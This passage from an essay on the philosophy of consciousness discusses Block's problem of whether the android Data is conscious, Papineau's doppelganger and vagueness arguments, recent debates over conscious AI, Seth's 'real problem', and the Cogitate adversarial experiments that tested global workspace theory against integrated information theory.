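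McLaughlin objects that we do have evidence. Babies behave very differently from adults, yet we are sure that they have experiences because their bodies are like ours. A robot that behaved exactly like a baby would give us little reason to think it had experiences. Block agrees that bodily likeness is important but denies that it is the whole basis of our judgement. When two creatures act alike, we infer that the causes are alike, and the shared cause might be experience itself, whatever it is made of. McLaughlin's examples seem to show that a similar brain is enough for a confident judgement, but not that it is necessary, which is what we would need to know about Data.

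The harder problem arises for a posteriori physicalists but not for a priori physicalists, on whose view Data is in pain by definition. Dualists have a version of it too, since they need to know whether the laws linking brains with experience are stated in terms of biology or, as Chalmers thinks, function. The question about Data also arises, in a less clear-cut form, for real animals such as the octopus, which differs from us both in its nervous system and in how that system works.

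### Asking the doppelganger

Scientists who study human experience depend on what people report, so they look for a property that is present whenever people say they are in pain and absent whenever they deny it. Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, accepts that this method can rule out many candidates. Activity that occurs only in stabbing pains cannot be pain in general, and neither can activity that also occurs in sensations of warmth. But if a chemical property of some activity passes the test, that activity's physiological, neural and computational properties will fit the reports equally well.

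Testing a creature that has only one of these properties would not settle whether pain is functional or chemical. Papineau imagines a silicon doppelganger with the same detailed organisation as ours but a different chemistry. Scientists prick it with a pin and ask whether it hurts, knowing that its organisation will make it say yes. If pain is the functional property, the answer is true, but if pain is the chemical property, the doppelganger means something else by "hurts". The scientists would already have to know which property pain is to interpret the reply.

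Reports from a person whose damaged pain mechanisms had been replaced with silicon would be no more useful as evidence. Papineau extends the point to men and women. If their pain mechanisms carried out the same computation with somewhat different arrangements of nerve cells, women could still trust one another's reports of pain, but they could not be sure that men meant the same thing by the word "pain".

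Biology and function may not be the only options. Some philosophers hold that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, which in turn depends on the creature's past interactions with its surroundings. On that view, a perfect physical copy of a person that formed by chance in a swamp might have no experience of red. Papineau points out that asking the copy whether it has one would be as useless as asking the doppelganger.

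### Whether there is always an answer

Block thinks there may well be a fact about whether Data is conscious, even if we have no idea how to discover it. Papineau thinks there is nothing to discover. He holds that our concept of pain is vague, because the chemical property and the functional one were both present whenever we used it, and nothing about the concept settles which one it refers to. *No way into Moggy's mind*, a review of his book on consciousness in Times Higher Education, explains this with Papineau's favourite comparison, whether he himself is bald. More facts about his hair would not settle it. Similarly, even an omniscient God could not decide whether a cat or a silicon doppelganger is conscious. This is a claim about our concept, and does not mean that the cat's experience is hazy.

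Peter Carruthers, who defended phenomenal concepts with Veillet, later reached a similar conclusion about animals. He argues in *Human and Animal Minds* (2019) that once we know how an animal's mind resembles and differs from ours, there is no further fact about whether the animal is conscious. Brown and Papineau apply the idea to the dispute between illusionists and a posteriori physicalists in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism*, and argue that there is no fact of the matter about who is right.

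Many people will find it impossible to believe that whether something is in pain could be only a question about a word. Once someone has counted the hairs on a man's head, the only question left is whether to call him bald. But when a cook drops a lobster into boiling water, it seems that the lobster either feels pain or doesn't, whatever words anybody uses. Even a very faint pain, such as someone half asleep might feel, still hurts a little.

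Block supports this objection with the example of heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Usage may never have settled whether heavy water is a kind of water, and if so, we can simply decide. Suppose we likewise decide to use "conscious" only for creatures built like us. We can still wonder whether what goes on in Data feels the same as what goes on in us. Block thinks that no new word we introduced would answer this question.

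Papineau can reply that "feels" is as vague as "conscious", so the question is still vague. Physicalists have some reason to agree with him. If experience is nothing over and above the physical, and we already know every physical and functional fact about the doppelganger, it is hard to see what the remaining fact could be. A dualist can say that the experience is either there or not. So the belief that there must always be an answer seems to fit dualism better, which may be a reason to doubt either the belief or physicalism.

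But Papineau's argument for vagueness is open to question. All the water anyone has drunk was H2O, so it was also either H2O or XYZ, yet hardly anyone thinks that "water" is vague between these two properties. A word can refer to only one of two properties even if they always occur together. Papineau would have to show that neither the chemical nor the functional property is a better candidate than the other for what "pain" refers to. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (*Dialectica*, 2006) concludes that his argument does not establish the vagueness he claims.

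### A dispute about silicon

The same disagreement has come up over computers. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Block and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi concluded that AI systems built on silicon are unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent they become, and that researchers should presume that they are not. They distinguished intelligence from consciousness, questioned whether carrying out the right computation is enough for experience, and appealed to theories on which experience depends on what a system is made of. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Block reached a similar presumption about Data, but present-day AI systems are an easier case because they are not functional copies of people, so there is less reason to think them conscious.

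In the blog post *Unconscious by default?* (2026), the cognitive neuroscientist Fleming objects to how Seth, Block and Tononi separate intelligence from consciousness. They count performing any function as intelligence. A machine that monitored its own thinking, or made information available throughout the system, would therefore count as more intelligent, however closely these processes resembled those in conscious people. Fleming complains that this rules out conscious AI by argument instead of by experiment. He also finds it arbitrary to suppose that only consciousness might depend on biology, when planning and imagination might too.

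The complaint seems fair against that one argument, though the other two do not rely on it. Fleming's approach also needs an assumption. He treats capacities that accompany experience in humans as a guide to experience elsewhere, but in humans those capacities also accompany living tissue. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, including Seth, show in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) how much depends on such assumptions. Their model combines evidence about a system with degrees of confidence in different views of which level of description matters, from outward behaviour to the organism's relations with its surroundings. Depending on the starting assumptions, it gave today's language models a probability of being conscious from below 0.01 to about 0.8. The researchers warn that this range reflects those assumptions and is not an estimate.

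### Seth's real problem

In *Being You* (2021), Seth proposes working on what he calls the "real problem" of consciousness instead of asking why there is experience at all. Researchers who take it up accept that people have experiences, describe what those experiences are like as exactly as they can, and try to explain, predict and control their features through mechanisms in the brain and body.

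For example, someone who looks at a coffee cup experiences a solid object with a far side they cannot see. A bad mood feels bad, but it is not experienced as an object with a hidden side. Seth suggests that the brain makes predictions in both cases. When a person looks at the cup, the brain predicts what is causing the signals from the eyes and how those signals would change if the person moved. In a mood or an emotion, it predicts and regulates the state of the body, which it has to keep alive. If he is right, this mechanism would partly explain why the two experiences differ in these ways, which a bare correlation between brain activity and experience would not.

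Seth's real problem concerns one of the four questions people may be asking when they ask why there is experience, namely why an experience has the quality it has. More exactly, it concerns Hurley and Noë's comparative gaps and leaves the absolute one open. Seth knows this, and hopes the remaining question will fade as the mechanisms become clearer, as he thinks the question of what makes matter alive did. His work could also help to decide which animals are conscious, but only by extending what holds in people to creatures more or less like them, and Block's problem concerns creatures too unlike people for that.

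Chandaria and colleagues draw a similar line between the hard problem and what they call the mapping problem, which is to work out which features of a system's organisation go with which experiences. They think people can work on the mapping whatever their metaphysics, provided they accept that there is a mapping to discover. The philosopher Andrew Lee wants to begin with the experiences themselves. According to Grierson's *Can We Solve the Mystery of Consciousness?*, Lee hopes to describe the structure of experience mathematically, so that researchers know what they are trying to match with the brain. He does not think an equation could fully capture what it is like to smell cinnamon.

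### The Cogitate experiments

In *Consciousness science*, a review of the field, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) cite a count of more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness and describe a sense of "uneasy stasis". They also report a survey of experiments bearing on the theories. Only 35 per cent had been designed in advance to test a theory's predictions, 7 per cent tested more than one theory, and 15 per cent ended up challenging a theory. Their recommendations include that rival theorists design experiments together and that researchers pay more attention to what experiences are like.

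The Cogitate Consortium had already tried the first of these. It brought together supporters of two theories and a group of neutral researchers. One theory was a neural version of Baars's global workspace theory, in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the head, has a large role in making information available. The other was Tononi's integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself and that the relevant network probably lies mostly towards the back of the cortex. The two sides agreed beforehand on the predictions and on what would count as failure. The neutral researchers collected and analysed the data, using a third of it to refine their methods and the rest for the test.

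*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 256 participants. The researchers scanned 120 with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow, and recorded the magnetic fields of the brain in 102. The other 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls. All the participants saw pictures of faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, from three angles, for half a second, one second or a second and a half. They had to spot particular targets, so most of the pictures were irrelevant to the task. This helped to separate the brain activity that goes with seeing from the activity that goes with doing the task.

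| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain carry information about what the person sees? | Predicted the back of the cortex, with nothing added by the front. This held. | Predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry it. This held for faces versus objects, but mostly failed for the angle of the picture. |
| What happens while the picture stays on? | Predicted activity that lasts as long as the picture. The implanted electrodes showed this in 25 of 657 places. | Predicted a burst when the picture appears and another when it goes. The first occurred, but none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair. |
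| Which areas act in step? | Predicted lasting synchrony within the back of the cortex. The synchrony was brief. | Predicted brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex. The planned measure did not show it, but another measure did. |

The differences in the first row were large. Using recordings from the implanted electrodes, a computer program could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy at the back of the cortex and about 70 per cent in the prefrontal cortex. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The pictures were easy to see and the participants were looking straight at them, so a weak stimulus cannot explain the failures. The missing burst at the end is a problem for the global workspace theory because people surely notice when a picture disappears. The missing synchrony is a problem for integrated information theory because the theory describes a network whose parts keep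 influencing one another.

The experiments did not refute either theory, however, because they tested claims about where in the brain consciousness arises, and supporters could give up those claims while keeping their theory's central idea. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, an October 2026 paper, the consortium declined to give a verdict, and supporters of the global workspace theory have published their own reading of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

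The participants saw every picture clearly, so the experiments compared one experience with another rather than seeing with not seeing. They therefore bear mainly on why an experience has the content it has. Even a complete success for one theory would have left Block's question open. Block (2001) points out in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness* that functionalists identify consciousness with a role, such as making information globally available, while others identify it with the biological process that plays the role in us. Both could welcome the discovery that people are conscious of exactly what their brains broadcast and still disagree about whether Data is conscious.

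Dualists could also welcome a discovery that the brain activity correlated with experience is at the back of the head rather than the front, since the correlation fits the laws they propose to link the two as well as it fits an identity. So it is not odd that Chalmers co-wrote the Cogitate paper. The causal argument gives a reason to prefer the identity, but the location of the activity doesn't make that reason stronger or weaker.
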